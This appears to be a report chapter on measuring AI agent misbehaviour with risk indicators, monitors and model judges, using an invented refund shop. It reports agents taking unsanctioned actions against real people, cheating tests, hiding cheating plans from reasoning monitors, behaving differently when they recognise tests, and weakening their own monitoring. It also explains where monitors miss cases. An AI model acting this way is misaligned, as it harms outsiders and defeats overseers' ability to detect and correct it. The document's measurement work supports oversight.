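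The best early sign may also change when the shop improves its software. If engineers build the identity check into the refund tool, unverified refunds should fall to zero, and the shop can no longer learn about the agent's behaviour by counting them. It could instead count the refund attempts that the tool blocks. A rise in blocked attempts would be worth investigating even though no money had moved, because the agent may behave the same way with another tool that lacks the check.

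The rate also doesn't measure severity. If the next 20,000 sessions contained only seven unverified refunds, but these averaged $350 instead of $75, the rate would halve to 0.35 per 1,000, which is below the threshold, while the money at risk would rise from $1,050 to $2,450. A shop that watched only the rate would miss this increase, so it could set another threshold for the total amount or for the largest single refund.

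### Key risk indicators

Banks and other companies use measures of this kind, called key risk indicators, to manage operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Institute of Operational Risk (IOR), a professional body, published guidance on these indicators in 2010 and later updated it. The slides of IOR's *Good and Bad Practices for Risk* define thresholds as preset limits that trigger warnings or alerts when an indicator reaches them.

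The slides also reject the idea of a "predictive indicator", because an indicator is data, and data exists only after something has happened. A lagging indicator describes the past, and a leading indicator can only mean a growing exposure in the present that may point to future problems. The shop's 14 unverified refunds are a record of what the agent has already done, and they are an early sign only of the losses that might follow.

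These indicators are still hard to use, despite long experience with them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, reviewed banks' practice in 2014. According to its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021), several principles had not been adequately implemented. The Committee named key risk indicators among the tools that needed further guidance. Simon Ashby, a member of the IOR council, has warned that a badly designed set of indicators "can be worse than having nothing at all". One reason is presumably that a green light on a chart discourages people from looking further.

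*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for developers of the most advanced models, pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator. The control indicator is useful because it measures how well the protections work in practice. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and if it can't, development stops until it can. In the shop's case, once unverified refunds passed 0.5 per 1,000, staff would have to check at least 98% of refunds above $50 before payment. If they managed only 80%, the head of refunds would have to switch off the refund tool.

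AI developers' plans often lack these details, if one framework's assessment is typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for how it defined the thresholds of its risk indicators. The framework named categories of benchmarks, but not the specific benchmarks it would use or the scores that would be too high. The graders also wanted to know what "meaningful" and "significantly" meant for the purpose of the assessment. They did credit the framework with basing some indicators on an analysis of how harm could occur.

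Some events are so serious that a single case should trigger an alarm, however many conversations the agent has handled. If the agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop can't wait for the rate to pass 0.5 per 1,000 conversations. The alarm should go straight to the person on duty, with instructions to stop the agent, secure the evidence and warn the customer.

A rate would also be misleading before the first such event happens. After 20,000 sessions without a case, the measured rate is zero, but a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit at 3 / 20,000, or one in about 6,700 sessions. At the shop's volume, 41 weeks without a case is therefore compatible with a disaster about every 14 weeks. The shop has better reason to feel safe if the agent has no access to addresses.

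### Actions, runs and incidents

Counting different things can produce different results from the same facts. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an evaluation of hacking ability in which some agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. This was a real incident, unlike the simulation in which AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra.

AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have used Mythos 5.

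| What to count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 19 / 122 | 0.16 |
| Runs with at least one action | 10 / 122 | 8% |
| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 / 43 | 21% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 / 35 | 3% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 / 44 | 0% |

Only 8% of runs went wrong, though a reader might take 0.16 actions per run to mean 16%. The average also depends on how long an agent persists. If one of the ten agents had taken ten more actions, the average would have risen to 0.24 per run, while the share of affected runs would have stayed at 8%. Actions per run is therefore better for measuring how much misconduct there was, and the share of runs for measuring how often an agent started.

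Neither figure is a count of separate incidents. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent and an ordinary confidence interval around the 8% would be too narrow.

Other definitions would have produced counts of zero. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. An indicator for sandbox escapes would therefore have counted none of the incidents. An indicator for real-world harm would also have been zero, because AISI found no evidence that any resulted. In the most serious case, that was largely because a person noticed something wrong and refused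 to go along with it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The test conditions matter as much as the unit. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 8% applies to these models under these conditions, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a refund agent.

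For the shop, the session is a sensible unit for comparing versions of the agent, because otherwise one customer who receives three small unverified refunds would count three times. The accountant will still want the number and amounts of the refunds. Publishing the counts along with the rate lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

### The Eticas taxonomy

The chain so far covers one category at one shop. An organisation with dozens of categories would want to build such chains systematically and compare its results with other people's. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that almost all of the at least 74 existing taxonomies of AI risk only list risks. Version 3.0.0 of their own taxonomy, which the auditing company Eticas released in July 2026, has ten categories and 70 active subcategories.

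Each subcategory has a stable identifier, so two auditors can show that they mean the same risk even if they test it differently. Each also has a list of mechanisms, the ways the risk can surface. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attach tests to these mechanisms and keep a harm, such as discrimination, separate from its causes, such as unbalanced data. Many other taxonomies list harms and causes side by side.

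This would suit the shop, which could divide "acting without authority" into skipped identity checks, split refunds and the use of another department's tools, and give each mechanism its own detector. A mechanism that has no detector yet would stay on the list as an empty slot. The shop would then see that its rate of unverified refunds covers only one mechanism.

The paper works through one example in full, the leakage of personal information. In the mechanism that it follows to a grade, personal data enters the model's context and later appears in an answer to someone else. The measure is the share of trials in which this happens. The figures come from a public benchmark, DecodingTrust, which had tested an early version of GPT-4 with email addresses:

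| Test condition | Leaks | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains no example of a leak | 0% | 1 |
| The prompt contains one example | 51% | 4 |
| The prompt contains three examples | 84% | 5 |

The worst of the three severities determines the grade, which here is E, the lowest. A label also marks the problem as systemic, because two of the three results reached severity 3 or higher. An average would have been 45% and would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model refused to leak when nothing encouraged it to but leaked after a single example.

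However, Eticas bases severity mostly on the failure rate, and consequences affect it only through the choice of cut-off points. The top severity starts at a rate of 60% when a model leaks data that the user has supplied, but at 30% when it leaks personal data from its training, because the people concerned don't know about the exposure. An agent that revealed one customer's address in 1,000 conversations would presumably fall in a low band, even though the consequences could be terrible. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognise this and say that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher severity whatever the rate. The shop would do better to make that exception a separate rule, with an alarm on the first leak.

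The example shows convincingly that a named risk can be turned into a grade. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for agents, because it uses text from an old chat model, and the published validation covers subcategories of privacy and bias but none from the taxonomy's agentic category. The authors call the thresholds a first calibration and keep those for other risks private, so outsiders can't check them. The paper discloses that Eticas sells audits, which explains the secrecy. The shop could still use the public part, which is free, and choose its own thresholds.

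### Weighted scores over seven domains

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, go a step further and combine several risks into one number. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Their framework has seven domains, namely governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behaviour and access control. The overall risk of an agent A is

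R(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇

where r is the agent's score in a domain, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of that domain.

Software generates 120 attack scenarios per domain, each a short conversation. A model judge then answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about the agent's conduct, such as whether it disclosed personal data without authorisation. The scenario's score is the share of questions on which the agent did badly. The researchers also reviewed high-scoring findings by hand and gave them slightly more weight.

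They tested a restaurant receptionist, which is a single agent, and a stock adviser made of three agents, each with four different language models. The averages, out of 100, were:

| Domain | Restaurant receptionist | Stock adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Output quality | 26.25 | 42.50 |
| Tool misuse | 15.00 | 28.75 |
| Privacy | 37.50 | 65.00 |
| Reliability | 21.25 | 33.75 |
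| Agent behaviour | 31.25 | 46.25 |
| Access control | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| Overall | 29.49 | 40.53 |

The overall figures almost exactly match a plain average of the seven domain scores, so the weights were in effect equal. Averaging can hide high scores in individual domains. The stock adviser had a moderate-looking overall score of 40.53, but it scored 65 for privacy and, with one of the models, 85 for agent behaviour.

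In an invented example, agent C scores 0.20 in all seven domains. Agent D scores 0.05 in six of them and 0.95 in access control, because it will give almost anyone control of a customer's account. With equal weights, C's overall risk is 0.20 and D's is (6 × 0.05 + 0.95) / 7, or about 0.18, so the weighted sum ranks D as safer.

Changing the weights is not a reliable fix, because a small change can reverse the ranking. If access control counted for more than a sixth of the total instead of a seventh, D would rank as the riskier agent, but few organisations could defend either figure. It is safer to set a limit for each domain and fail any agent that doesn't meet all of them. Taking the worst score, as Eticas does, also flags D, but that score alone can't distinguish an agent with one bad domain from an agent with seven.

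The same problem occurs inside a single scenario. If an agent passes four questions out of five but deletes every booking in the restaurant, it scores 0.2. The researchers manually review scores above 0.6, so this one wouldn't trigger a review.

One of the domain scores also counts missing data as an absence of risk. The stock adviser's low figure for access control includes a zero from a model that had runtime errors during the test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the errors were probably compatibility problems rather than a security feature, but they keep the zero in the average. Without it, the figure would be 15.00 instead of 11.25. An indicator needs separate values for "not measured" and "no risk found".

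As in OpenAI's deliberately provocative tests, the scores don't measure how often worrying behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers replaced scenarios that drew no worrying response from a cautious baseline agent. The framework is useful for finding weak spots without access to an agent's code. The domain scores show where to look, and the overall score adds little further information.

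### Loss of skill among staff

Some risks are hard to turn into an indicator even at the first step, because there is no single harmful event to define. If the agent handles nearly all refunds, for example, the shop's staff may gradually lose the ability to judge a difficult claim, which La Malfa and colleagues would class as capability erosion. Eticas places this loss of skill in a category that it describes as emerging and has not yet made public.

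The shop could use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the skill, but each candidate misses something:

| Proxy | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Share of the agent's proposed refunds that staff reject | It falls if the agent improves, and also if staff stop reading |
| Time that staff spend on each approval | Experts can be quick, and a slow approval may only mean a coffee break |
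| Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch | It tests attention to a proposed answer, not the ability to work one out |
| Results on old cases without the agent's help | Staff know that it is a test, and people who have left don't take part |

Working through old cases without help is probably the best of these, because people have to use the skill itself. But the sample would be small. If six members of staff each judged ten cases a quarter, a fall from 54 correct answers to 50 could easily be chance, though it might be the start of a real decline. The shop would need several quarters of results to be reasonably sure, and by then some of the skill might be hard to recover.

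The test is also limited because its cases come from the shop's past and so have known answers, while the staff's judgement matters most for claims unlike any the shop has handled before. The score also would not show whether staff are still confident enough to overrule the agent, or whether new recruits, who have never handled refunds without it, are learning the job.

People may also disagree about the concept. It may be no loss if staff can no longer recite the refund limits from memory, just as few people regret being unable to do long division quickly. The shop's managers would have to say which abilities they want to keep, and a good place to start is with those the other indicators depend on. For example, when unverified refunds pass their threshold, the agreed response is to send refunds to staff, which protects customers only if staff can still tell a good claim from a bad one.

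## How far can the figures be trusted?

An indicator's accuracy depends on the detector behind it, and every detector makes mistakes. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Suppose that a company's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories, 100 of which contain serious misconduct. The company's monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (invented figures):

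| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor classifies about 99% of all trajectories correctly, but only 95 of the 10,094 it flags contain misconduct, a precision of about 0.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate of the misconduct.

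Precision measured in a test where misconduct is common is a poor guide to precision in deployment, where misconduct may be rarer. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on 855 responses from agents with long-term memory. The judge flagged 287 responses as unsafe, and 175 of them were unsafe according to the human labels, a precision of 61%. It missed only two unsafe responses. But 21% of the responses in this test were unsafe. If only 1% had been, and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 6%.

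Very low rates need particular care because false positives can make up most of the flags. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags among 54,218 tasks. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless tasks would produce about 27 flags, so such a figure means little unless someone has checked the flagged cases. According to OpenAI's developer page *misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that the agent's actions need review.

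### Adding stages of review

A company can raise precision by having a stronger model reread the flagged trajectories and sending people only what that model confirms. In this invented continuation, the stronger model keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms that reach it, and people keep 95% and 1%:

| After this stage | Real cases left | False alarms left | Precision | Overall recall |
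|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Stronger model | about 86 | about 200 | 30% | 86% |
| People | about 81 | about 2 | 98% | 81% |

People now read about 285 trajectories instead of 10,094, which takes 24 hours instead of 841 at five minutes each. But a later stage dismissed 14 real cases that the monitor had caught, nearly three times as many as the monitor missed. The company can limit this loss by rereading a sample of the dismissed flags, which is much easier than searching the 989,906 unflagged trajectories.

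The stronger model's error rates must be measured on flagged trajectories, because the harmless runs that reach it are the ones that look most like misconduct. It will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary runs.

A monitor that misses fewer cases of misbehaviour usually raises more false alarms, so adjusting a single monitor does not solve the problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off across the models it tested as monitors, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The balance also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. For sycophancy and bias, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many cases.

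### How many cases does a monitor miss?

Precision is easy to measure because staff can check the flagged cases. Recall is harder because checking those cases doesn't reveal the ones the monitor missed.

One solution is to plant cases. If the invented shop's engineers add 50 made-up unverified refunds to the monitored traffic and the monitor flags 45, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. But engineers can only plant misconduct they have thought of, and their fakes may be easier to spot than real cases.

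Customers and staff report cases that nobody designed as tests. If customers complain about 20 false promises and the monitor had already flagged 16 of them, its recall on reported cases is 80%. Its recall may be lower on unreported cases, since a customer who believes a false promise has no reason to complain yet.

The shop can also review a random sample of the conversations the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 20,000 conversations for false promises, and staff confirm 120. They then read 1,000 of the other 19,800 and find three more cases. At that rate, the monitor missed about 59 cases, so its estimated recall is 120 / 179, or 67%. Because the estimate of missed cases rests on only three, the confidence interval for recall runs from about 41% to 91%. The method hardly works for very rare misconduct, as with OpenAI's random 5%.

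Recall can be much lower than a company expects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In an overlapping batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

The model judge had flagged more problems than this suggests. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the basket. But the judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it marked 113 of those 114 conversations down for tone of voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule.

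This is one company's product, and the simulation favoured difficult conversations, so recall would probably be better with ordinary customers. But the shop could easily make the same mistake. If its indicator counted only politeness scores, it would read zero even if the judge flagged in every case that the agent had paid before checking identity.

People miss cases too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found a defect in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations, and the same calculation gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. On that estimate, one of the reviewers found only about half of them. (If both reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle defects, the true number is higher still.)

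### Correcting a rate for the monitor's errors

Once a company has estimated a monitor's error rates, it can correct the observed rate. Let θ be the true share of bad trajectories, r the monitor's recall, and s its specificity, the share of harmless trajectories that it leaves alone. The share p that it flags consists of real cases and false alarms:

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for model judges:

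θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the shop's check of false promises, recall was about 67%. Staff rejected 80 of the 200 flags, so about 0.4% of harmless conversations set off a false alarm and specificity was 99.6%. The next 20,000 conversations produce 300 flags, or 1.5%, and staff have no time to check them. The corrected rate is

θ = (0.015 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.011 / 0.666 ≈ 1.65%

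That is about 330 conversations. The false alarms and missed cases happen to almost cancel out here. The corrected rate would be 2.7% if recall were 41%, the low end of its interval, and about 0.8% if the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.4%.

The same errors distort success rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, an agent that is right half the time would score 60% and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real gap of 40 percentage points would be measured as 24.

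Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Letting the judge grade more answers doesn't remove that uncertainty. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 answers with human labels. They recommend starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

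The correction becomes unstable when the monitor is so weak that r + s − 1 is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a recall (r) of 55% and a specificity (s) of 50%, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by 20 points.

The correction also fails when the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, because the result is then negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier had wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero means that the classifier can't measure the rate, not that there are no cases. Zhang and colleagues point out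 that if a monitor flags nothing, as theirs did, no correction can recover the true rate.

Finally, the formula assumes that the error rates stay the same. A new version of the shop's agent might word its false promises differently, so the shop should measure recall again after each major update.

### When there are no cases at all

If each of n independent runs has a probability p of misconduct, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This rule of thumb, called the rule of three, gives the limit of 3 / 20,000 for the shop's worst events. After 3,000 runs without a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million clean runs.

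The rule assumes that the monitor would have caught every case of misconduct. If it catches half of them, the limit after 3,000 runs doubles to 0.2%. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and misconduct depends mainly on the task, the limit for new tasks could be closer to 3 / 30, or 10%.

Zhang and colleagues used the rule on their pass-or-fail check. The check caught none of 23 defects, so its recall for such defects could be as high as 3 / 23, or 13%.

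### Do model judges agree with people?

Many behavioural figures, including the compliance and severity scores of Rabanser and colleagues, rely on model judges, so the judges' errors carry over into the figures.

Raw agreement with people, like accuracy, can look high simply because misconduct is rare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

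The agreement score κ is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The two reviewers of the coffee agent's conversations agreed on 90% of them, but they would have agreed on 74% by chance, so κ was only 0.61.

Judges do well when the question is concrete and the criteria are detailed. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators assessed 100 trajectories of phone agents and agreed on 97% of the tasks (κ = 0.94). *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, compared a judge with four people who each graded 26 to 47 trajectories, and κ was at least 0.64 for each person. *DailySafe* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to rate the safety of multi-turn interactions. The model's verdicts matched manual ones in 89.7% of a sample of 300, though the reviewers rechecked the disagreements and may have been influenced by the model's answers.

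*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. Two to four people labelled each of 931 phone-agent trajectories as a success or a failure, and settled disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues then tested six judging methods, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Before discussion, pairs of people agreed 88.4% of the time, so the best judges were roughly as good as a person. A simple method that showed the judge up to 48 screenshots was the most accurate with three of the five models.

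Wang and colleagues warn that misjudging 10% to 15% of trajectories can substantially change how agents rank. In the hardest cases, one judge model was too strict and another too lenient. A company that changes its judge may therefore see its agent's success rate change even though the agent is the same.

Agreement can vary just as much between questions. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, had three people label 200 runs of coding agents, took the majority view, and compared it with three judges:

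| Question about the run | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it do what it was asked? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

All three judges were weak on the last question, the one a success rate is supposed to answer. Do and colleagues explain that answering it requires the judge to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. Short phone tasks are easier to follow, which may be why judges did better in the phone studies.

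Agreement is lowest when the label requires interpretation. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents in New York, had three models judge 200 trajectories. Pairs of judges had a κ of 0.62 to 0.76 on how directly an agent headed for its destination, but only 0.13 to 0.30 on how susceptible it was to manipulation, because a harmless detour and a successful manipulation can look alike in the record. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one model with one person on 56 steps and found a κ of 0.22 for whether a step involved planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The sample is tiny, but the result gives no reason to trust such labels. Three newer models did better in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), with a joint κ of 0.76 for the broad type of action in ten trajectories and 0.71 for narrower types. Those models followed a shared codebook, and their agreement doesn't show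 that their labels are correct.

The shop can therefore trust a judge's count of missing identity checks more than its count of customers the agent "pressured".

### Monitors that share the agent's faults

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's faults. The usual safeguard is to use several different monitors, as OpenAI does.

That helps less than one might expect, because different models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

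k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were most correlated between closely related models. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

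These studies tested judgements of text, not of agents' trajectories, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors of agents. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same case only 1% of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss 0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. The second monitor would still be worth having, since it more than halves the number of missed cases, but it wouldn't give the tenfold reduction expected from independent errors. These correlations don't measure deliberate collusion.

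A monitor from another developer seems to be about as accurate as one from the agent's own developer. In *iOSWorld*, larger judges and judges from the agent's own model family agreed with people no better than the others. But a simple rule, the payment company's records and a person who reads a random sample probably add more than another language model, because they are less likely to fail for the same reasons.

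### Training towards the indicator

The figures can also go wrong when a developer uses the same judge to train an agent and to grade it. Wang and colleagues used judges to reward a phone agent during training, and found that judges that scored higher on their benchmark also produced better agents. But an agent trained with a poor judge learns to do what the judge wrongly rewards. If the shop's judge accepted the word "verified" as proof of identity, training would reward the agent for skipping the check, and the judge would then count fewer unverified refunds.

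Lee and colleagues argued in 2025 that some reported improvements may come from judges' errors instead of better models. Agents will also sometimes cheat to get a higher score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests in 2026. Developers should therefore keep at least one judge and some tests out of training, as OpenAI did with two of its tests for GPT-6 Astra.

### Recognising a test

Rao and colleagues only suspect that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported more direct evidence. They trained a model not to break rules covertly, which greatly reduced such behaviour in tests. However, the trained model's output also more often included remarks that it was probably being tested, and this awareness seemed to account for part of the improvement.

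As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent recognises 60% of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the runs it takes for real. The measured rate of rule-breaking will be 2%, but the rate in use will be 5%.

An agent that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. If GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in AISI's 2026 simulation partly because it had noticed that it was in a simulation, the test exaggerated the danger. Testers can compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may notice without mentioning it. Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise, and monitoring agents in real use avoids most of the problem.

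### Reasoning records that reveal less

An agent's recorded reasoning often shows why it did something, but penalising bad reasoning during training can make the record less reliable. In 2025, OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When a monitor penalised those plans, the model learned to leave them out and went on cheating. An indicator based on its reasoning would have shown an improvement even though the model was still cheating almost as much.

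Records can also lose information for ordinary reasons. For example, Claude Code stopped storing the model's reasoning in local transcripts in 2026. Even a complete record is useful only if the monitor understands it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors of reasoning tended to react to particular phrases and miss misbehaviour that was visible only when the reasoning was taken as a whole. It also found that different monitors could give very different results.

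The shop can guard against this by pairing any indicator based on reasoning with one based on actions. If the agent stops mentioning shortcuts but takes as many as before, the record of its reasoning has become less informative. The logs also need protection. In October 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding work.

### What a published figure should state

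A reader can judge a behavioural figure only if it comes with some information about how it arose. For the shop's rate of unverified refunds, that could look like this (invented):

| Item | What the shop states |
|---|---|
| Population | 20,000 refund sessions with real customers over 41 weeks |
| Conditions | Chat service only; no identity check built into the refund tool; versions of the model, instructions and scaffold |
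| Coverage | 97% of refunds; the telephone line is missing |
| Detector | A simple rule flags refunds with no earlier identity check, and a model judge confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Error rates | The detector caught 45 of 50 planted cases; staff agreed with all 14 cases that it confirmed |
| Result and interval | 0.7 per 1,000 sessions, 95% interval 0.4 to 1.2, not corrected for missed cases |
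| Who measured | The shop's refunds department; nobody outside has checked |

Test conditions can affect a figure more than the choice of model does. In Do and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of system tasks with one scaffold, 11% with another and 5% with a third. A figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be close to meaningless if the scaffold weren't specified.

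How far a figure can be trusted depends partly on who measured it. Companies have reasons to prefer favourable results, and outsiders examine different things, as METR and Redwood Research did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring.

Few published figures include all seven items, and error rates are probably the hardest to supply. If the shop hasn't measured its detector's recall, it should write "not measured" in that row.
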